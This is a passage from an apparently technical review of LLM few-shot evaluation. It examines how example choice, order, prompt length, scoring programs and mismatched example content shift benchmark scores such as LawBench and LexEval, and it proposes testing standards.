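The choice of examples is another source of error, and testing more questions does not reduce it. In LawBench, Fei and colleagues found that results varied with the example used, then picked one at random for the final test. As in LexEval, the reported effect of examples on a task is therefore the effect of one particular set.

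Lu and colleagues (2022) showed that some orders of the same examples gave nearly the best scores then available, while others reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. In work that first appeared in 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied formatting details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. That figure is an extreme, since the median gap for GPT-3.5 across 53 tasks was 6.4 points, though the largest was 56.

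More recent measurements find smaller but persistent effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, drew ten example sets for each task, put each set in ten different orders, and tested every combination on the same 500 questions. Across 15 models, changing the set moved accuracy by a standard deviation of 2.3 points and changing the order moved it by 2.0. Five of the models show the range (standard deviations in points):

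| Model | Same examples, new order | Same order, new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Two testers who each picked their own examples would therefore get scores about 2.5 points apart on average, even with the same model and questions. A change of two or three points on one task, from one example set, is almost no evidence about the effect of examples in general. Larger models were usually steadier, but GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to example order than the average model in the study. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so it is still unclear how much the strongest models' scores vary.

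The benchmark average is again more reliable than the score on a single task, because each task has its own examples and their lucky and unlucky choices partly cancel. If the spread in *Order Matters* applied to LexEval, the choice and order of examples would add an error of about half a point to the 23-task average. The actual error was probably larger, since LexEval used only three examples per task and older models. Combined with the error from the questions, this means that changes of about 1.3 points, such as those of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, are close to the largest that noise can produce.

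Other recent studies suggest that the spread depends heavily on the task and on how the examples are chosen. *TraceLLM* (2026), which uses models to link software requirements to related documents, tested five random example sets with five runs each and found that performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08 on its scale. In some cases a random set clearly beat the zero-shot prompt. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) reports results over eight random seeds and five orders. On separating subjective from objective sentences, Gemma-2 2B averaged 68.0 percent with five random examples, with a reported spread of 7.1, and 91.5 percent with examples that resembled the question, with a spread of 1.2. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) found that the answer in a single example significantly changed the scores of most of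 the five small models it tested.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same examples. Scores stayed stable on classification tasks but varied more on reasoning tasks as the number of examples grew. Many professional questions are closer to reasoning than to classification, so adding examples may not make their scores more stable.

Prompt layout is another source of measurement error. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between examples shifted accuracy by as much as 30 points. A zero-shot prompt has no such separators, so this error can easily be mistaken for an effect of the examples. Rewording a prompt can even change which model scores higher, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes in reviewing an earlier comparison of 20 models on 39 tasks.

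### Correct answers that the scorer misses

Most benchmarks use a program to find the answer in a model's reply, and the program may look for a particular format. A few-shot example shows the model that format, so the score can rise even if the model has gained no knowledge.

Under LawBench's scoring rules, a change in how a model writes its answer can change its score. On multiple-choice tasks, the program checks which options appear in the reply and marks it wrong if it finds more than one. A model that writes "A is wrong because the contract was void, so the answer is B" scores nothing, even if B is correct. An example whose answer is a single letter would fix this. The rule for scoring calculations of the sum of money in a criminal case has the opposite bias, because it accepts a reply if any number in it matches. A model that writes out its whole calculation gets several chances to be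 right, so an example that teaches it to give a single figure could lower its score.

These losses can be large. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a typical pattern-matching program was tested on replies to MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. It found no answer in 47.4 percent of the replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, but in only 1.3 percent of those from the largest Gemma-3. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared program scores with human judgments of the same replies. Llama-3.3-70B scored 84.0 percent by the program and 89.0 by human judgment, and the program ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B while humans ranked them the other way round. That five-point gap is larger than the gain in average score from examples for any model in LexEval's main tables that has averages both with and without them.

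Scores on specialised benchmarks also depend on how replies are marked. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, one model scored 0.3 percent when the whole reply had to match the answer exactly and 80.0 percent when only its beginning had to match. A similar failure seems likely in one LexEval result, where Baichuan-13B-base fell from 15.6 to 1.0 percent on identifying similar cases when it received examples. A score that far below guessing suggests that the scoring program could not parse the replies, or that the prompts were badly truncated, rather than that the model had become worse at comparing cases.

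Two studies link prompt format more directly to whether a scorer can read the answer. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six prompt wordings on six models with 10,000 mathematics problems each. The scorer read only answers in a marked box. A prompt with one example was the most accurate on four models, and the paper reports missing boxes separately because accuracy alone would hide them. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five ways of asking for an answer across four models and seven tasks. Differences in how often the scorer could read the answer explained much of the difference in accuracy. The prompts all had the same number of characters after padding, so length is an unlikely explanation.

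But unreadable answers don't explain all the score changes in LawBench. Fei and colleagues recorded how often their program failed to extract an answer. For GPT-4 the rate was 1.5 percent without an example and 1.6 percent with one, and it changed just as little for most other models. For the legal model Wisdom-Interrogatory, the rate fell from 4.4 to 1.8 percent with an example, yet the model's average score dropped by 3.7 points.

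The share of replies that the scoring program cannot read does not capture the reward for brevity. LawBench scores reading comprehension by the overlap between the reply and a reference answer, so extra words lower the score. With one example, InternLM2-20B-Chat rose from 33.5 to 70.7 on this task, while the share of its replies across all tasks that the program could not read hardly changed. Part of that gain is probably real progress in following the required form, which a user might value, but the gain is weak evidence that the model understood the documents better.

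### What would establish a reversal

To show that examples make a model worse, a test has to rule out these explanations together. A reasonable minimum would be:

1. **Enough questions.** *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating in advance how small a difference a test can detect. If examples flip a fifth of the answers, a paired test on 500 questions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 5.6 points. Detecting two points takes about 3,900 questions.
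2. **Several example sets.** Testers should draw at least ten sets at random from outside the test questions, vary their order, and report the mean and spread. With the spread in *Order Matters*, ten sets would fix the average effect to within about 1.5 points either way.
3. **A fair zero-shot prompt.** It should specify the form of the answer as exactly as the examples do. Testers should also try both prompts in more than one layout.
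4. **Full prompts.** The software should record the length of each prompt and stop if it has to cut one. If some cannot fit, testers should report results separately for the questions that fit in both conditions.
5. **Two ways of scoring.** Testers should report the share of replies that the program could not read, and have people or a second model check a sample of the rest. If the reversal disappears under the second method, the examples changed the form of the answers.
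6. **Repeated runs and a paired test.** Testers should run each prompt more than once, publish b and c, and correct for the number of comparisons. LexEval's main tables allow 207 comparisons between scores with and without examples, on nine models and 23 tasks. At the usual threshold, about ten would look significant by chance alone. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* deals with this by the Holm–Bonferroni method, which holds the most striking result to the strictest threshold and then relaxes it step by step.

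A claim that examples make no difference needs its own test, because failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, checked whether differences between conditions were reliably smaller than two points on a set of 1,037 questions. An official test of 77 questions was too small for this check.

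Testers should also publish the exact prompts and raw replies, because scores alone might never reveal a mistake in the prompts. For example, DCGM's testing program once had a bug, since fixed, that showed models the answer choices for one task without the question or the passage.

Li and colleagues reported no error bars because running so many models was expensive. Testing ten example sets on LexEval's 14,150 questions would take 141,500 replies from each model, before any repeats. A test of two or three models on the tasks with the largest reported reversals, such as Qwen-7B-Chat on named-entity recognition, would need only a small fraction of that.

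## The view that examples hurt by making the input too long

Li and colleagues guessed that three examples had made LexEval's inputs too long, but they did not test this. Other researchers have tested whether longer inputs hurt performance, mostly by surrounding one question with more and more text and recording how often models still answer it correctly. Their results make a better case for the length explanation than Li and colleagues did, although much of that evidence comes from prompts longer than LexEval's.

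### A hard limit and a soft one

If a prompt exceeds a hard limit, the software truncates it or the run fails. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B ran out of memory at 1,024 examples, the largest number tested. But truncation explains little of the change in LawBench scores or of LexEval's largest reversal.

At a soft limit, the model receives every token but uses them less well. In its strongest form, the length view is that this harm begins far below the advertised context window and grows with each example. Examples also help by showing the form of the answer and sometimes the reasoning, so the score rises or falls depending on whether the benefit exceeds the harm. That would explain why the same three examples raise one model's score and lower another's, since models differ in how much length hurts their performance and tasks differ in how much an example can help.

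The most direct reason to expect longer inputs to hurt is attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier text. For each token it writes, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If the weights were equal, a 20-token sentence would get 8 percent of the total in a 250-token prompt and 0.7 percent in a 3,000-token prompt. Trained models concentrate their attention, so the real dilution is smaller, but any weight given to an example is unavailable for the question.

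Models also tend to find information at the start or end of a prompt more reliably than information in the middle. In a few-shot prompt, the examples are in the middle, between the instruction and the question. This bias could explain why a model ignores its examples, but it explains less well why they would make its answer worse.

Part of the loss on long inputs may come from training. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, link it to a position bias that models learn in training. Training on longer stretches of text is not a simple remedy. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), longer training windows first improved next-word prediction and then made it worse. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's next word, the best window was 2,048 tokens. A model built for very long inputs may therefore be somewhat less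 accurate on short ones.

### One question in a longer prompt

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) isolated the effect of length by keeping the question and the necessary facts fixed. They built 300 true-or-false questions that each require combining two facts, such as that a person is in a certain living room and that the room has a marble floor. They padded each prompt from about 250 tokens to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 92 to 68 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the models lost more than half of their lead over guessing when the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words.

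Accuracy dropped with every kind of padding, though by different amounts. It fell even when the padding only repeated the two relevant paragraphs and so added no irrelevant text, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less in that case. Paragraphs from other questions in the same task, the padding most similar to few-shot examples, usually did less harm than passages from unrelated books. The decline became pronounced beyond 500 tokens, regardless of where the relevant facts appeared in the input.

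As the prompts grew, models more often gave neither of the two permitted answers, and some leaned towards "false". Few-shot examples would normally help prevent the first failure by showing what an answer looks like. The padding contained no answers, so the experiment measured the harm from length without the benefit of examples. Levy and colleagues also found that next-word prediction improved with length while reasoning got worse, so a developer who checks only prediction would miss the problem. They do not explain the decline in reasoning.

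One possible cause is that the models fail to find the relevant text. Du and colleagues tested this by putting the facts at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and unrelated essays in between. Separately, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without error, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2 percent lower than on the short versions.

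They then removed the distraction in steps. Scores still fell when blank space replaced the essays. They also fell when the filler was masked, an arrangement that keeps the question far from the facts but stops the model from attending to anything in between. The table gives the change in points for masked filler of different lengths, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model and test | Score with no filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
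|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.1 | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 62.8 | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 64.5 | −2.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 53.8 | −4.7 | −7.5 | −11.0 | −11.8 |

The 3,750-token column is the most relevant to few-shot prompting, because three long solved cases could easily reach that length. Losses of 2 to 11 points would be enough to cancel the gains from examples in LexEval. But *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that masking is a fair baseline for length. One plausible objection is that masking leaves a long gap between two pieces of text that the model processes as adjacent, which rarely occurs in training.

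Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o dropped 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU. Claude's figures are hard to interpret. Its MMLU score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it probably failed to answer in the expected form, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the Hong Kong tests. The published results also list identical numbers for Claude on two quite different tasks, which looks like a copying error.

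Shortening the prompt recovered much of the loss. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant facts, then answer from that copy alone in a fresh prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. But the method removes the distracting essays as well as the length, so we cannot tell from this result which of the two caused the loss.

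### Longer prompts made of good examples

Essays and blank space are poor substitutes for examples, because examples are supposed to help. In an appendix to *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) lengthened prompts with actual examples. They paraphrased problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions, and kept 318 pairs of paraphrase and original. Each paraphrase, with its worked solution, served as an ideal example for the original because the same steps solve both.

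One such example raised accuracy well above the scores with no examples and with unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues then lengthened the prompt by repeating the ideal example or by adding unrelated examples. Both helped at first, but as the prompt kept growing, accuracy fell and ended lower than with no examples. In the repeated version, every added token was correct and relevant, so poor content cannot explain the fall. However, few users would paste in the same example many times, and repetition may itself reduce accuracy, apart from its effect on length.

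A second comparison used ordinary examples. Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, solved MATH500 problems after reading worked solutions, some chosen at random and some retrieved because they resembled the question. The retrieved solutions belonged to harder problems and were much longer:

| Examples in the prompt | Average prompt, tokens | Correct, % | Wrong replies that gave an example's answer, % of all replies |
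|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5 | none possible |
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 |
| One retrieved | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 |
| Three retrieved | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 |

The two prompts of about 3,800 tokens scored almost the same, as the length view predicts, although one held three examples and the other held one. With the longest prompt, shown in the last column, 73.5 percent of replies were wrong, and nearly nine in ten of those gave the answer to one of the examples. Among replies that did not answer an example, the model was right 74 percent of the time, against 80 percent with three random examples. So it could still do most of the mathematics, but it often answered the wrong problem. Length made that mistake far more common, but the mistake also required other problems in the prompt.

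The same method also had opposite effects on different models. Three random examples lowered Ministral's score by 19.4 points and raised that of Gemma 4, a small Google model, by 10.2. Gemma often failed to put its answer in the required form, which an example demonstrates, so it probably had more to gain.

### Scores against the number of examples

If each example does some harm by lengthening the input, and later examples help less than earlier ones, scores should rise, peak and then fall. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, looked for this pattern in software engineering. They asked seven models to sort written software requirements into functional ones (what a program must do) and non-functional ones (such as how secure or fast it must be). A harder version had twelve classes. They gave the models between 0 and 160 examples, chosen by TF-IDF, a measure of shared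 vocabulary that gives more weight to rare words.

| Model | Context window, tokens | Two classes | Twelve classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | Peak at about 5 to 20 examples, then slow decline | No significant drop |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16,000 | Peak at about 5 to 20, then slow decline | No significant drop |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 128,000 | Peak at about 5 to 20, then slow decline | Steep decline |
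| Gemma-3-4B | 128,000 | Peak at about 5 to 20, then slow decline | Steep decline |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,000 | Levels off | Clear gain from 120 to 160 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | Keeps improving | Steady overall, but rises and falls when rare classes count equally |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128,000 | Declines from the start | Steep decline, worst beyond 80 |

These declines began while the inputs were still short. The larger dataset has about 90,000 words in 6,118 labelled sentences, or about 15 words per sentence, so 20 examples with their labels take up roughly 500 tokens and 160 examples take up roughly 4,000. Context window size explains little about which models got worse, since Mistral-7B improved with a window a quarter the size of LLaMA-3.2-3B's.

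Tang and colleagues call the pattern over-prompting, but most of their curves fall from a peak without showing a reversal. LLaMA-3.2-3B is the clear exception. The method picks the most similar examples first, so each additional example is less relevant than the one before, and the decline could come from weaker examples as well as from a longer prompt. When the researchers relabelled the data to match the current industry standard, every model reached its peak with fewer examples, even though the requirements were the same sentences and the length of each example hardly changed. This is evidence that length is not the only cause.

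Other studies put the peak in very different places:

- In *AdapShot*, Qwen2.5-7B needed 256 to 512 examples for its best score on most tasks. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76 percent at 256 examples to 73 percent at 512 on a science quiz, a change that a different choice of examples could also produce.
- *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), which tested translation into languages with little training data, found that scores usually peaked at about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. They dropped when examples filled half or more of the context window, and occasionally approached or fell below zero-shot.
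- Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, found the same rise and fall on mathematics problems with four small models, averaged over 20 runs.

Hu and colleagues also gave up to 1,300 examples to two Qwen2.5 models with context windows of a million tokens. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, though the 14-billion-parameter model held up better than the 7-billion one. In a comparison with instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, three examples in the prompt matched tuning on 5,000 pairs. With more data, scores kept improving with tuning but declined with examples in the prompt. A firm with a handful of solved cases would therefore do well to put them in the prompt, but one with thousands would get more from training on them.

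### Diminishing returns in theory

In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) give a mathematical reason to expect weaker returns from long lists of examples. A small model receives pairs of numbers generated by a hidden wavy function with some noise, and must predict the output for a new input. The best possible predictor is known in this artificial setting, so the researchers could count how many extra examples the model needs to match it. For modest accuracy, which took about 19 examples, the model needed about 10 percent more examples than the best predictor. For the highest accuracy it reached, it needed about 45 percent more.

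The analysis splits the avoidable error after t examples into two parts:

error(t) = B(t) + E(t)

B(t) is the error that even the best predictor makes because t examples do not settle what the function is. It can only fall as t grows. E(t), the excess risk, is the further error that comes from the model's own shortcomings. Suppose that beyond some point E(t) never drops below a floor Δ. Let N be the number of examples that the best predictor needs to bring its error down to q. The model then needs at least S(q) more:

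S(q) ≥ the smallest t for which I(Y; D | H) > Δ

Here Y is the answer to the Nth example's question, H is the prompt up to that question, and D is a batch of t + 1 further examples. I(Y; D | H) measures how much the batch would reduce the uncertainty about Y. In words, the model must use more examples to compensate for its floor, and each one adds less information than the last.

A rough version shows how quickly the gap grows. If B(t) falls as C/√t, with C a constant, then

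S(q) ≳ C²/(q − Δ)² − C²/q²

With C = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the best predictor needs 100 examples to reach an error of 0.1, and the model needs about 123. To reach 0.02, the best predictor needs 2,500 and the model needs 10,000. The model can never reach 0.01. Larger models and longer training prompts lowered the excess risk but did not change this pattern.

The theorem does not prove that examples hurt. Throughout most of these experiments the model's error kept falling as examples were added, only more slowly than it should have. The split does give an exact condition for a reversal, though, which is that the excess risk rises by more than the other part falls:

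E(t) − E(0) > B(0) − B(t)

In the experiments, excess risk rose sharply once the prompt was more than about twice as long as the training prompts. The right-hand side matters just as much for professional work. If three solved cases give little information about the law that governs a fourth, B(t) hardly falls, and even a small loss from the added length lowers the score.

### Three short examples are not a long prompt

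Many of LexEval's prompts were short, including those on which Qwen-7B-Chat's scores collapsed, which counts against the length explanation. Prompts that fit in the context window could still be long enough to hurt performance, since Levy and colleagues found marked losses beyond 500 tokens. But if length were the cause, whether through such losses or through truncation, long tasks should suffer before short ones, and Qwen-7B-Chat's scores did not follow that order.

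Some models also get worse with even less text. In *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), three or five examples lowered Llama's score on one task, classifying software requirements, but raised every other model's. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, dropped to 43 percent with a single example, recovered to 61 percent with two, and settled in the low forties with more. If length caused the drop, the second example should have lowered the score further.

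More careful experiments on length support the same conclusion. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text of 1 to 300 tokens lowered the model's preference for the right answer, but the harm stopped growing at about 50 tokens. The text's position in the prompt made little difference. The 50-token limit partly supports the length view, since even a short example can exceed it. But it also implies that three examples should do little more harm than one, which counts against that view.

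*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested input length separately from the number of items a model must handle at once. Scores fell as the number of items grew, but padding each item with irrelevant text had little further effect.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* challenges this view most directly. It tested five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With neutral filler, four of them kept an accuracy of 97 to 100 percent up to 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did so up to 32,000. The researchers also measured how much attention the relevant text kept as other material competed with it. Over 126,473 trials, this measure explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in accuracy loss, while length explained 2 to 8 percent. These tests involve finding a fact in a long text, which is easier than legal reasoning, and the reasoning losses that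 Levy and colleagues found may not follow the same rule. Still, dilution seems to depend more on what else is in the prompt than on its length, and solved cases that resemble the question compete strongly for attention.

### Long examples and current models

The length view still largely holds when the examples are long, as with whole judgments, hospital records or source files, and when users supply hundreds of them. Larger context windows have not removed this problem. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on the same kind of document questions with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of input. The median model scored 10.4 points lower with the longer input. GLM 4.5 Air fell from 92.5 to 72.0 percent, and only one model showed no loss. Much of the drop came from models inventing answers about things the documents never mentioned.

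*ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most models' scores fell steadily up to 128,000 tokens, by about the same amount each time the input doubled, and some dropped abruptly beyond that point. Reasoning models scored higher on average at every length and lost a smaller share of their scores as the input grew. The paper did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and its tests use long documents rather than solved examples.

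Most three-example prompts are shorter than the shortest input in ATLAS, but prompts with long legal documents can be much longer. If a lawyer puts three 10,000-token judgments in front of a fourth of the same length, the prompt grows from 10,000 to 40,000 tokens, which is two doublings. At the rate ATLAS found, performance would drop by about half as much as it does between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The three judgments would have to improve performance by more than that to be worth including.

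## The view that examples hurt by what they contain

Correct examples can still lead a model to a wrong answer. Suppose a prompt holds three theft cases, each with the sentence the court imposed. An accountant stole €200,000 from an employer, a man with nine earlier convictions burgled a flat, and a member of a gang picked pockets in three cities. All three went to prison. The question is about a fourth man, who had one earlier conviction and took a €200 coat from a shop. The court only fined him, but the model may answer "prison" because the examples make prison look like the usual outcome of theft.

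Misleading content in the examples would explain performance losses in short prompts, where prompt length is a poor explanation. But after a bad result, people can always find something suspicious in the examples, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that deliberately change their content.

### Correct examples and useful examples

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, distinguish an example's correctness from its usefulness. An example is correct if its answer is the one that the task requires. Its usefulness is the change in the model's error rate when someone removes it from the prompt:

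usefulness = error without the example − error with the example

Suppose a model gets 20 percent of petty theft cases wrong after reading two solved ones, and 26 percent wrong when the accountant's case is added to the prompt. The accountant's case then has a usefulness of −6 points, although its answer is right. The same example might be useful for a court that hears only large frauds. An example's usefulness therefore depends on the rest of the prompt and on the questions, while its correctness does not.

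To explain how the two come apart, Qiu and colleagues treat the prompt as a mixture of evidence from two kinds of input. P₀ is the kind that the real questions come from, P₁ is another kind with equally correct answers, and ρ is the share of examples of the second kind:

P(ρ) = (1 − ρ) P₀ + ρ P₁

In the theft prompt, ρ is 1 because all three examples are serious cases and the question is about a minor one. Replacing the burglar with a shoplifter who paid a fine would lower ρ to two thirds.

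A model need not give every example equal weight, so the derivation adds a second quantity, m, the share of the model's total weight that falls on examples of the second kind. If the shoplifter's case stands last and gets half the weight, m is one half although ρ is two thirds. For an example of the second kind with weight w,

usefulness ≈ −[w(1 − m) / (1 − w)] × (rise in error per unit of m)

An example hurts if evidence of its kind raises the error on the real questions, and it usually hurts more when the model weights it heavily. Under the formula, each example has zero usefulness when m is 1, because removing one serious case still leaves only serious cases. Testing examples one at a time could therefore miss the harm they do together.

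Nobody can measure these weights directly in a model, and Qiu and colleagues call the theory an explanatory abstraction rather than a full account of the mechanism. The theory predicts the direction in which a mismatch should push the error, but not a score.

### Altered sentences with correct labels

Their main experiment uses short film reviews that a model must label positive or negative. The researchers altered reviews so that the sentiment flipped, and corrected the labels to match. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, for instance, and it becomes negative when "can" changes to "can't". Each prompt held 32 examples, each with a written instruction to classify sentiment, and the researchers repeated every condition with 100 random draws. The software let the models answer only with one of the two labels, so unreadable replies cannot explain the results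 (percent correct on ordinary reviews):

| Model | No examples | 32 original | 32 altered, correct labels | 32 neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| LLAMA-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| LLAMA-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| LLAMA-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| LLAMA-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
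| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

LLAMA-2-7B fell from 96.4 percent without examples to 56.9 percent with 32 correct ones, not far above guessing. LLAMA-3.1-8B fell from 98.2 to 66.0. The paper's main text describes 96.4 and 98.2 as the scores with original examples, but its full results list them as the scores without any. The drops of 39.5 and 32.2 points are far larger than any change in LexEval's averages.

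This probably happens because an altered review keeps the word "wonderful" but is labelled "negative". If a model relies on the adjective and overlooks "can't", about 16 examples will look like praise labelled as criticism, and the model may reverse the labels of ordinary reviews too.

Larger models were usually less affected by this, but not always. LLAMA-2-70B scored 9.7 points lower with examples than without them, while LLAMA-2-13B scored only 0.9 points lower.

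For the neutral column, the researchers replaced the reviews with factual statements such as "The sun rises in the east" and kept the format of the prompt. Most models' scores fell little or not at all. Thirty-two sentences unrelated to films therefore did much less harm than 32 examples with strong evidence of the wrong kind, so neither the number of examples nor a general disruption of the prompt explains the collapse. This conclusion is less certain for LLAMA-2-7B, which still scored 10.8 points lower with neutral sentences than with no examples.

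Eight original reviews among 32 prevented more than half of the damage. With the other 24 altered, LLAMA-2-7B scored 80.3 percent. With half of the examples altered, it scored 95.0 percent, whereas it would have scored about 78 if the loss had grown in proportion to the share altered.

Qiu and colleagues then put altered reviews in the question as well. Without examples, Qwen2.5-32B labelled 79.1 percent of these correctly. Its accuracy fell to 37.3 percent with 32 ordinary reviews as examples and rose to 99.2 percent with 32 altered ones. This is better evidence for mismatch than the first test, because the harmful examples were ordinary and only the questions had changed. The pattern held for many models but not all. On altered questions, altered examples lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4 2B from 52.7 percent without examples to 28.8 percent, and that of Qwen3.5-2B from 58.2 to 15.8 percent,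 perhaps because these two models could not handle negation well enough to learn from the examples.

These alterations are artificial, since few people would fill a prompt with reviews that all deny what they seem to praise. The test is also small. Every score without examples corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 110, so one review changes the score by 0.9 points. A law firm could still create a similar mismatch by accident, for instance by taking its examples from published judgments when most of its own cases are too routine to be published.

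### Harder tasks and the place of the altered examples

In the tests of logical reasoning, each question gives a set of facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The prompt held eight examples with worked reasoning. To alter them, the researchers added irrelevant facts and shuffled the rest, leaving the reasoning and the answer as they were. On the hardest level, averaged over five runs, the results were (percent correct):

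| Model | No examples | 8 original | 8 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| LLAMA-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Every model here scored lower with altered examples than with original ones, but most still scored much higher than with no examples. LLAMA-3.1-8B scored slightly lower than it did without examples, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. So badly chosen examples more often reduced the benefit than reversed it. On the easiest level, the alterations made almost no difference.

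Qiu and colleagues report that small models' scores fell more. This is clear on the middle level, where LLAMA-3.1-8B lost 4.8 points and the 70B version lost 1.2. On the hardest level they lost nearly the same amount, 5.9 and 5.3 points. The paper gives each loss as a percentage of the model's own score, which makes the weaker model's loss look larger.

A similar split appeared on school mathematics problems when irrelevant numbers were added to the 16 examples. On the more complex problems, LLAMA-2-7B fell from 50.5 to 28.2 percent, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did not get worse. But on the simple problems, the 70-billion version also lost 6.4 points.

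In some models, the harm also depended on where the altered examples were placed, and no one position was worst for all of them. With 28 of the 32 film reviews altered, LLAMA-2-7B scored 72.9 percent when the altered reviews were scattered at random and 58.1 percent when they were next to the question. That fits the idea that examples have unequal weights and the last ones count most. LLAMA-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 92.8 percent with the altered reviews next to the question and 85.2 percent with them at the start.

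### Bias towards the commonest label and the last one

Earlier research had found a simpler way for correct examples to mislead a model. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt (majority-label bias) or near its end (recency bias). Given four film reviews as examples, three positive and then one negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative, so the last label outweighed the majority. Changing only the order of four examples could move its accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent.

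Majority-label bias also explained why a single example often gave lower accuracy than no examples. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 topics, adding one example lowered its average accuracy from 36.0 to 25.9 percent because it often repeated that example's topic. LawBench's one-example prompts carry the same risk, though all four general models in its detailed results did better with the example.

The theft prompt has both problems, since prison is its only label and also its last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without examples gives prison a probability of 30 percent for the man who took the coat, and that the three prison cases multiply the odds of prison by four. The odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, so the probability becomes 63 percent and the answer changes from a fine to prison. For a first offender who started at 5 percent, the same fourfold increase in the odds gives only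 17 percent, and the answer stays the same. A skewed set of examples thus changes the answer in borderline cases, where a lawyer most wants help.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the push and divides it out. The tester replaces the facts of the new case with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. Without bias, two labels would each get 50 percent. In the invented example, the three prison cases would raise prison to 80. The corrected score for each label is

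corrected score = p(label, real case) / p(label, "N/A")

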